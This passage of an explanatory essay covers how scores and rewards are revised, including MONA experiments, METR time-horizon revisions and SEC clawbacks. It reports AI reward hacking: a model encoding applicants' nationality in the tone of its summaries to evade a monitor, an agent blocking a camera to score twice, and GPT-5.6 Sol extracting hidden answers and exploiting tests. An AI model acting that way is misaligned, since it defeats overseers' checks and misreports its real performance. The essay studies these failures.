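where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened afterwards.

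Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that must pass them. It earns reward for correct tests, even if they cover little of the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and poor code that passed them. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

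In the loan environment, the same model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues biased the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model with ordinary training learned to hide it in the tone of its summary, which the monitor did not detect. For two applicants with identical finances, it described the Welsh applicant's debts as very low and the English applicant's income as leaving very little to spare. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

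The last environment is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a block going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with another block and then score twice. Each block adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the tampering route takes 30, the totals are 0.9 and 1.7, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors tampering. Under MONA, blocking the camera loses 0.01 for the move and earns no approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the published data. After ordinary training, the agent tampered 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

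The overseer there calculated the value of every move. Heath replaced it with a classifier trained on examples to recognise good and bad moves. The best version still never tampered, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the poor result to incomplete training. The pilot therefore doesn't show how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer, and an agent that rarely finishes the task has had little chance to discover tampering.

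MONA also lowers performance when the overseer's forecast is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss to avoid harmful plans that people don't understand. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, except where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

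Developers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimize over several steps. In the grid, agents with a longer horizon usually did the task better, especially when the overseer's forecasts were noisy, but they were also more likely to block the camera.

### Whether the two methods conflict

Each method removes one way the agent's behaviour can affect its score. Using simulated outcomes removes the effect through the evaluator's forecast but leaves the effect through the measured outcome, while MONA does the opposite.

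| Source of the score | How the agent can raise it without doing better |
|---|---|
| The user's forecast after a conversation | Make false promises |
| A simulated outcome | Find advice that the simulation overrates, or steer the simulated user |
| The measured outcome | Tamper with the measurement or exploit biased data |
| An overseer's forecast of each step | Mislead the overseer about that step |

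If the shop used MONA with customers as the overseers, a false claim about a television would get high approval, just as it does with immediate feedback. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but acknowledge that it still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval now. They also say that MONA cannot prevent flattery in single replies. An overseer who checked each claim against the product table would remove the problem in the shop, but that overseer would have to know more than the customer does.

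Scoring actions by simulated outcomes fails in the loan environment, where Farquhar and colleagues tested a method very close to it. They had a frozen copy of the model make a loan decision from each summary, and used the result as the summary's approval. The model in training soon learned again to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy acted on it. This happened without an inflated forecast, because the summary changed the simulated decision and the biased data counted that decision as correct.

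The methods conflict when a developer must choose one of them for a task, and the choice depends on whether the forecast or the outcome is more trustworthy. In the shop, the outcome is what the customer cares about, and the chatbot can easily corrupt the forecast. In the loan environment, the overseer's rule against using nationality is right and the recorded outcomes are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues argue that forecasts will be the safer choice for systems far more capable than people, provided other methods deal with deception in single steps. Their argument is strongest where an agent has many ways to tamper with results, and weaker for advice to the public, where the agent is often talking to the person who makes the forecast.

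Many schemes fall between a pure forecast and a real outcome. An overseer could approve only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally, which is very safe but restrictive. The overseer could instead judge how useful a step is to the agent, or pay experts to judge it, but experts have their own incentives. For example, if the overseer used a prediction market to forecast loan scores, traders who spotted the hidden nationality would bet on a high score, and their bets would reward the agent for hiding it.

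### Learning from the gap between forecast and result

*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses both the forecast and the result. A language model predicts whether its own answer will succeed, and a program then checks the answer. If the prediction was wrong, the answer gets a weight of 1 + α in training instead of 1. The result determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and the prediction affects only the size of that change.

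The researchers sort the cases into confident successes, overconfident failures, underconfident successes and expected failures. On science questions, 34.2% of the answers that a 7-billion-parameter model predicted would succeed failed after ordinary training. With α = 0.5, the rate was 20.9%, and average accuracy was slightly higher (65.7%, up from 63.0%). Giving the same extra weight to randomly chosen answers lowered the failure rate only to 33.3%, while giving it to all failures lowered the rate to 25.0%. In longer conversations, α = 2 produced the fewest overconfident failures for one training method, but only because the model had begun to predict failure almost every time.

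The method is weak when results depend on luck, because an unlucky result looks the same as a bad forecast. Suppose an agent uses two plans equally often, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 40% of the time. Success counts as +1 and failure as −1, and the agent always predicts the likelier result. The better plan averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the worse one −0.2. If results that contradict the prediction count double, the better plan averages 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the worse one 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training favours the worse plan. The agent can avoid this by answering that it is uncertain, since such cases get no extra weight. Luck matters little for science questions, where a given answer is either right or wrong, but it would matter for the server updates.

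*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model's forecasts. Before acting, the model predicts what could go wrong or what it will need to know. Afterwards, a copy of the model that is given the completed attempt makes the same prediction, and training moves the original forecast towards the copy's. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts even when every attempt at a task fails. The usual training method compares a group of attempts at one task, so the model learns nothing when they all get the same reward. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, every attempt failed in 98% of the groups. Training on results alone ended with a success rate of 0.0%, and adding the forecast training raised it to 60.6%. The copy is also given the correct answer, so some of the gain may come from that and not from hindsight about the attempt.

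Both methods rely on the result being correct. They can train a model to predict its score, but if the score comes from biased loan data or a blocked camera, the model learns to predict a faulty score.

### Predicting late results from early ones

A developer can also wait for a short time and predict the rest. Online companies do this constantly, because they care about effects over months or years but usually run experiments for days or weeks. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a way to combine several early measurements into one prediction, called a surrogate index. If Y is the long-run outcome, S the early measurements and X what the company knew about each user beforehand, the index is

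$$\mu(S,X)=E[Y\mid S,X].$$

The company estimates μ from old data that includes Y. It then runs a short experiment and compares the average index of users who got the new product with that of users who didn't.

Suppose that in old data, each extra day of use in the first week is associated with eight more days over the next six months. If a new ranking of videos adds 0.1 days of use in the first week, the index predicts a gain of 0.8 days. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind such a prediction. The two groups in the experiment must be comparable, and early and late results must be related in the same way in the experiment as in the old data. The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the early measurements capture every way the change affects the long-run outcome.

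Surrogacy fails if the ranking promotes clickbait, because users' loss of trust doesn't show in the first week's visits. It can also fail because users differ. People with a lot of free time use a service more in both the first week and the following months, so part of the eight days may reflect free time instead of the effect of early use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this makes the index overestimate long-run effects, and that the prediction can even have the wrong sign.

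In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers used a surrogate index, which combines early measurements, to estimate how a company's targeting of customers would affect revenue over 18 months, then checked the estimates against the actual revenue. From the second month on, the estimates from the index were statistically indistinguishable from those based on the actual figures. Combining the early measurements mattered, because choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months alone did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

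*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 15 online platforms and found that short-run and long-run effects usually had the same sign. The early value of the outcome itself often predicted the long-run effect as well as a more elaborate index did. In 200 experiments at Netflix, deciding after two weeks whether to launch a change would have given the same answer as deciding after two months 95% of the time, though two months is still a short time for a long-run outcome. Such agreement can also be misleading, because if only one change in ten deserved a launch, a rule that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) therefore also measured how many of the worthwhile changes the early decision caught. It concluded that the chance to run more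 tests probably outweighed the loss of reliability.

The exceptions mostly involve content quality, prices and attempts to get more money out of users. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and they saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube made sensational videos less prominent, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months. An agent that learned from the early figures would have kept the clickbait in both cases.

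Training makes such exceptions more likely, because it searches for whatever raises the early measurement. In the shopping study, for example, the rating given straight after a conversation was significantly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, but not for the one trained on those immediate ratings. A developer who had learned the relationship from the first chatbot and applied it to the second would have predicted about the same utility for both, although the first averaged 0.43 and the second −0.16. The relationship therefore has to be checked again on the trained model, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

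## What to do with scores already given when the estimate changes

By the time someone revises an estimate, a company may have paid bonuses or trained a model on the old scores. Suppose a developer pays a team $1,000 for each 0.1 percentage points by which a model's measured rate of harmful answers falls below 2%. At a measured rate of 0.8%, the team gets $12,000. Regrading then puts the rate at 1.4%, which would have earned only $6,000. The developer has four options:

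| Option | Who bears the error | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the old score alone | The developer if the score was too high, the team if it was too low | Getting a good first measurement and avoiding later checks |
| Recompute the score for use in later decisions, but leave the money | Anyone who made plans based on the old score | Trying to influence how the regrading is done |
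| Give the old result less weight than newer ones | Teams whose good results are old, even if they are accurate | Saving effort for the period just before a review |
| Recover the $6,000 | The team | Checking the measurement, or preventing the revision |

If the estimates are efficient and pay is linear in them, leaving old scores alone costs nothing on average and lets people plan, which is why the EU fixed the forecasts behind its budget requirements. Leaving them alone works badly if a team can inflate the first measurement, because the team keeps the gain.

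Recovery removes that gain, but it is usually one-sided. Let m₁ be the pay based on the first estimate and m₂ the pay based on the revised one. If the developer takes back overpayments but never makes up underpayments, the team ends up with the lower of the two. For an efficient estimate, this averages

$$E[\min(m_1,m_2)]=m_1-\tfrac12E|m_2-m_1|.$$

If corrections can only lower a team's score, and revisions of $6,000 up and down are equally likely, the team loses $3,000 on average, even though the first estimate was unbiased. The loss grows with the size of the revisions, so teams will prefer work that is easy to measure. Correcting errors in both directions removes the loss.

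### Stored rewards and PEBBLE

In reinforcement learning, on-policy algorithms learn from the current policy's latest experience and then discard it, while off-policy algorithms keep the agent's experience in a replay buffer and reuse it many times. Each entry records a state, the action, the next state and the reward, so when a developer retrains the reward model, the old entries still contain rewards from the previous version.

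Suppose the old reward model scores action A at 5 and action B at 7, while the new one scores them at 2 and 4. Both versions put B ahead by 2, so they make the same prediction about which action people prefer. But if the buffer holds A's old score and B's new one, the agent compares 5 with 4 and learns to prefer A.

On-policy algorithms avoid this problem but need much more experience. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made off-policy learning work by recomputing the old rewards. Their method has six steps:

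1. The agent explores without a reward model. It earns a temporary reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, which gives the teacher varied behaviour to judge.
2. The teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the program adds these choices to its stored preferences.
3. The program trains the reward model to predict the stored choices.
4. It runs the new reward model on every entry in the replay buffer and overwrites the old reward. The states and actions stay as they were.
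5. The agent collects new experience, labelled by the current reward model, and learns from random samples of the whole buffer.
6. After a set number of rounds, the program returns to step 2.

The fourth step also replaces the temporary rewards from the exploration phase, so the agent can use that experience to learn the task.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel isolated the effect of relabelling on only one task, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk using 1,400 comparisons that a program made from the true reward. Across ten runs, relabelling clearly improved the robot's true reward, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. On three walking and running tasks, the full method matched an agent trained directly on the true reward, while an on-policy method did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward. That comparison doesn't isolate relabelling, because the two methods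 also used different learning algorithms.

Researchers still use the technique. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained an agent to control the lights at a simulated crossroads. A language model replaced the teacher and compared traffic scenes by how many vehicles got through and how much carbon they emitted. After each update of the reward model, the program relabelled the whole buffer, which takes more computation as the buffer grows. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses a vision-language model as the judge, describes a fixed-size buffer that limits the memory and computation needed to store experience and process rewards.

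Relabelling makes the stored rewards consistent with each other, but they can still be wrong. In *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), PEBBLE often performed poorly when the simulated teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Relabelling also can't help if the environment has changed, because the recorded next states are also out of date. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) instead changes how often the agent reuses each entry, based on how much the environmental change affects that entry. On four simulated robot tasks, this improved performance by 11.5% over existing ways of choosing entries.

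### Discounting old preferences

When people's preferences change, their old comparisons become a poor guide. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, to give older ones less weight. The model minimises

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(h_i),$$

where T is the present time step and tᵢ is the step at which someone made comparison i. The term hᵢ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, and σ turns it into a probability. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest step has a weight of 1, and one from 50 steps earlier has a weight of 0.08.

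Son and colleagues labelled 10,000 pairs of answers using one reward model up to a certain date and another after it, then measured how well the trained model predicted the second reward model's choices. When the two reward models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, discounting older labels improved accuracy by as much as 20% over methods that ignored dates. In another test, preferences moved gradually from American survey opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it. When preferences did not change, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO.

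The right discount factor, γ, depends on how much preferences have drifted. In Son and colleagues' theory, γ approaches 1 as the limit on total drift falls, so every comparison counts equally if there is no drift. In some of their tests, they set γ using the date when preferences switched, which a developer may not know. In a simpler simulation, though, final accuracy was stable for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9.

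Discounting older labels is the wrong remedy when people's preferences stayed the same but the labels were mismeasured. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of comparisons over 100 steps, and a faulty form reverses every choice in the first 50. Discounting by γ = 0.95 per step reduces the reversed labels' share of the total weight from 50% to 7%. Flipping them back would remove the error and let the developer use all the data. If the form was faulty in the last 50 steps instead, discounting raises the reversed labels' share to 93%. If raters favoured long answers throughout, discounting leaves the bias unchanged and adds noise. The standard error of a simple average grows by about 60%, because the weighted data carry as much information as 39 equally weighted steps.

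A label's weight should therefore depend on its reliability, which may be unrelated to its age. A developer who knows how often labels are wrong, but not which ones, can adjust training for the error rate. Son and colleagues cite a version of DPO by Chowdhury and colleagues that does this. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) instead rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred examples as a group, so that single wrong labels matter less. At an error rate of 40%, this method and all those it was compared with still did worse than with cleaner labels.

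### What relabelling leaves in the policy

Relabelling corrects the data for future training, but it does not change the policy's weights, the numbers that earlier training adjusted to earn the old reward. Suppose a language model can give a plain or a flattering answer. The old reward model favoured flattery, and training has cut the probability p of a plain answer from 50% to 0.1%. The corrected reward model scores the plain answer higher by Δ. If a single adjustable number (the log odds) controls the choice, the average training step is proportional to

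$$p(1-p)\Delta.$$

At first, training moves this number 250 times more slowly than it would have from 50%, because the model so rarely tries the plain answer. A replay buffer may also contain few examples of the behaviour the new reward favours, because the agent filled it while pursuing the old reward.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests how much of the old reward's influence survives when developers repeatedly retrain the reward model. The researchers trained a language model with 410 million parameters and used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters, treating its scores as the truth. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the large model chose between them, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on the choices. They then optimized the policy against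 the small model.

The gap between the small model's scores and the true scores narrowed over the rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the latest comparisons or a sample of the same size from all rounds. Averaging the successive reward models or their scores did no better than using the newest model, although combining scores came close to pooling the data when the reward models were larger.

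Over-optimization carried over between rounds mainly through the policy. Results improved every time when each round restarted from the model as it was before any reinforcement learning. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the same method of sampling comparisons worked well with a restart. Long training had also made the policy's answers less varied, which left less for further training to select from. Starting from a blend of the previous starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimized most did not recover.

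Pooling all the data is the opposite of discounting, but the two findings are compatible. Wolf and colleagues' simulated rater never changed its preferences, so old comparisons remained valid, whereas Son and colleagues deliberately made old ones obsolete. Restarting also discards whatever the policy had learned correctly. The models were small, and simulating a rater with fixed preferences doesn't test what happens when raters share a fault.

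### Recovering executives' pay

When a company restates its accounts, its executives may have received bonuses based on the wrong figures. Rule 10D-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2022 to carry out a 2010 law, requires companies listed on American exchanges to recover the excess. It covers incentive pay that current or former executive officers received in the three completed financial years before the company had to prepare the restatement. An older law already required chief executives and finance chiefs to repay bonuses after a restatement resulting from misconduct. The new rule applies regardless of fault, as the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) explains.

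Suppose an executive earns a bonus of 2% of profits above $100 million. The company reports a profit of $150 million and pays $1 million. It later finds an error and restates the profit as $130 million, which would have earned $600,000, so it must recover $400,000. According to an SEC staff guide, companies calculate this amount before tax. If the executive paid 40% tax on the bonus, they kept only $240,000 of the excess, but the company must still recover $400,000, whether or not the executive can get the tax back.

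A bonus with a threshold can lead to a much larger repayment. If the executive had received $1 million for reaching a profit of $140 million, the company would recover all of it if the profit were restated to $130 million and none of it if the profit were restated to $141 million. If the bonus depended on the share price, the company has to estimate how much of it resulted from the error and recover that amount.

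A company can skip recovery only in a few cases, such as when the cost of enforcement would exceed the amount owed. It cannot compensate the executive for the loss, and an exchange can delist a company that doesn't comply. The rule applies only to errors that break reporting requirements, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong does not trigger it.

The SEC expected the rule to make executives more careful about accidental errors and to reduce the gains from deliberate ones. Whether it has done so is difficult to measure because many companies had already adopted recovery policies voluntarily. Measurement may become harder if the SEC adopts a proposal, described in Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), to remove some of the required disclosures about recovery while keeping the duty to recover.

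Executives may also respond by trying to avoid a restatement. The rule covers both "Big R" restatements, which reissue old accounts because of a material error, and "little r" restatements, which correct smaller errors that would distort the current year's accounts. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks* cites an SEC staff estimate that "little r" restatements may be about three times as common. If the rule covered only "Big R" restatements, executives would benefit from having an error classified as "little r". They still benefit if the company decides that an error is too small to require either.

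### Is recovery without fault fair?

The main objection is that executives may have to repay money because of an error they could not have known about. Two of the SEC's five commissioners voted against its clawback rule, partly because they considered it too broad. According to Marsh's *Perils broaden as SEC finalizes clawback rules*, Commissioner Hester Peirce warned that by one count the rule could apply to up to 50,000 employees. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful*, argues that the rule also requires recovery in circumstances that Congress did not authorise.

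Supporters answer that the rule doesn't punish anyone. Executives would not have received the excess if the accounts had been correct, and the Senate committee behind the law thought it unfair to shareholders to let them keep it. An executive may have acted reasonably given what was known at the time (ex ante) even if the bonus was too large in hindsight (ex post), so asking for the excess back does not imply blame.

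This defence works best when repayment leaves the executive no worse off than correct accounts would have. Tax can leave the executive worse off, and so can decisions they made because of the money. American benefits programmes allow for this. *Overpayment, Waiver, and Recovery* describes a rule that waives repayment when the recipient was not at fault and recovery would defeat the purpose of the benefit or be "against equity and good conscience". The Social Security rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *404 509 against equity and good conscience defined* (2023) gives the example of a widow who enrolled her daughter in a private school because of her monthly benefits.

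Executives have a weaker claim to such an exception, because they know in advance that their bonuses are provisional and can save part of them. If only those at fault had to repay, executives would also have a reason not to look closely at doubtful figures. But recovering a bonus from someone with no influence over the accounts does not make the accounts more accurate, so the argument for recovering it depends entirely on fairness to shareholders.

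### Where the comparison with a trained model fails

A developer cannot take back a reward the way a company can take back an executive's bonus, because the reward was a number that determined how training changed the model's weights. Giving the model a negative reward later is another training step that starts from the current weights, so it does not produce the weights the model would have had with the correct reward.

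The threat of recovery also affects a model differently from an executive, who can read the rule and take more care before any error occurs. Training shapes a model through the rewards it actually gives, so announcing that they are provisional does not by itself change what the model learns. A model that can anticipate the correction might take more care, but it might also try to prevent it, like the robot that blocked the change from rocks to diamonds.

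Unlike a company, which can't rerun the past three years with correct accounts, a developer can retrain a model with the revised reward if it saved the weights from before the faulty one was introduced. Wolf and colleagues did this at small scale with their restarts. For a large model, it could mean repeating months of work, and it doesn't correct the answers the old version has already given users. The people who trained and released that version are much more like the executive, since their bonuses may depend on the same scores and they can respond to the threat of having to repay them.

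## How measurements of AI systems have been revised

Published scores for AI systems also change after people have started to rely on them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has documented such changes in unusual detail. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes.

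### What goes into a time horizon

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results. If t is how long a task takes a person, the predicted chance of success is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if β is 1 and 30 minutes if β is 0.5.

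METR observes only passes and failures. It estimates h and β from these, and must also estimate t. For most tasks, it pays professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is 4 hours for times of 2 and 8 hours. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher guesses its length. In January 2026, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Its later analysis found that 80% of single human times fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of the guesses within a factor of 4.

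If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the predicted success rates and the horizons' doubling time stay the same. An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. For example, if the true length rises only eightfold whenever METR's estimate rises tenfold, a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 145 days.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks are longer than METR estimated, and horizons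 have grown faster than it reported.

Using arithmetic means would make the average task length about 25% longer, according to one of the original study's main authors, writing for METR. METR leaves out people's failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler found that counting those attempts as evidence of task length raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

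The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven scale for its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, without fixing the shape of that relationship in advance. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

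### A new set of tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks. Most of the removals and updates dealt with problems such as confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. METR then retested 14 models. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
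|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, equivalent to growth of 6.9 times a year instead of 4.6. METR also changed its testing software. When it ran the old tasks on the new software, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while the estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. METR attributes most of the overall changes to the new tasks and to chance.

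The high estimates rose and the low ones fell, so these revisions resemble neither "news" nor "noise", the terms economists use for revisions to national accounts. Six related models are too few for a serious test, but the pattern fits METR's explanation that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR accepted a slight change in the quantity it was estimating because it thought the new suite was better. The January figures therefore partly reflect a change in what was measured, and GPT-5's old figure was not necessarily wrong for the old tasks.

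The new suite narrowed the uncertainty. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR warned that even the new suite had few tasks that the latest models could not do.

### How extra successes can shorten a horizon

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, without retesting any models. The program had been subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from its measure of fit, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. According to METR, removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12.

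A flatter curve of success rate against task length gives a strong model a longer horizon, because most of the tasks are shorter than that horizon. The data fix the curve at those shorter lengths, where success is above 50%, and a curve that falls more gently from there reaches 50% at a longer task length. Most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so flattening the curve shortens that horizon.

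Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person under 15 minutes. As a test, METR changed the data so that the model passed all of them, then refitted the curve. The estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record.

The fitting procedure chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so confident predictions that turn out wrong lower a curve's score sharply. Suppose a model passes 90% of its attempts at some easy tasks. A curve that predicts 99.9% success on them scores about as badly as one that predicts 50%. The procedure therefore lowers the slope, β, so that the curve predicts more failures on easy tasks. Because the formula has only one slope, the curve also falls more gently for hard tasks.

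METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6 for the real data and about 0.95 for the changed data. These values give the following predicted success rates:

| Length of task | Real results | All tasks under 15 minutes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 64% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

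The first curve makes a failure on a one-minute task about seven times as likely as the second does, so a few such failures are strong evidence for it. The curves cross between 5 and 6 hours. Beyond that, the second curve, which is steeper, is lower and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 50% horizon therefore fell, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Results on very long tasks could show which curve is right for them, but the suite had no tasks over 30 hours.

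The 12-hour figure depended partly on how often the model failed at trivial work, which is weak evidence of what it can do in a day. The change substantially affected only Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite.

### How far one figure can move

METR tried other reasonable ways of calculating the same model's horizon:

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
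| Standard method after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The shared slope predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than any other method METR tried. The noise adjustment addresses selection bias, since METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks it estimates to be longest. METR added further random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a case with no errors. This kind of extrapolation is unreliable, and METR could not rule out a true effect anywhere from zero to a 60% reduction.

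About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Almost all of that drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems. On one of them, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks are also optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. METR therefore suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If so, the lower estimate is no more accurate than the higher one.

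All of these values lie within the published confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as reported by the journalist Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The interval accounts for variation in which tasks were sampled, but not for the choice of curve or errors in task lengths.

METR found that most reasonable changes would lower the figures for recent models. Anyone who expects such a revision should already have a best guess below 12 hours, because nobody can predict how an estimate will be revised if it already uses all the available information. But METR did not test the effect of counting people's failed attempts. If ErnestScribbler's range applies to Opus 4.6, that change alone would raise its horizon to between 15 and 18 hours. Both adjustments correct the same human times, one for random error and the other for missing data, and it is not obvious which matters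 more.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code with the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

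| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The figures are so far apart because they depend on how METR counts cheating. For example, a model might attempt a 20-hour task ten times, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cases of cheating. Its success rate is 20% if METR counts cheating as failure, 40% if it discards those attempts and 70% if it counts them as successes. Because the suite has few long tasks, differences like these largely determine where the curve reaches 50%.

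Each treatment depends on an assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would never have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it always would have. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

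METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The standard figure of 11.3 hours fits that conclusion best, but agreement with the trend is weak evidence that a new model has not departed from it.

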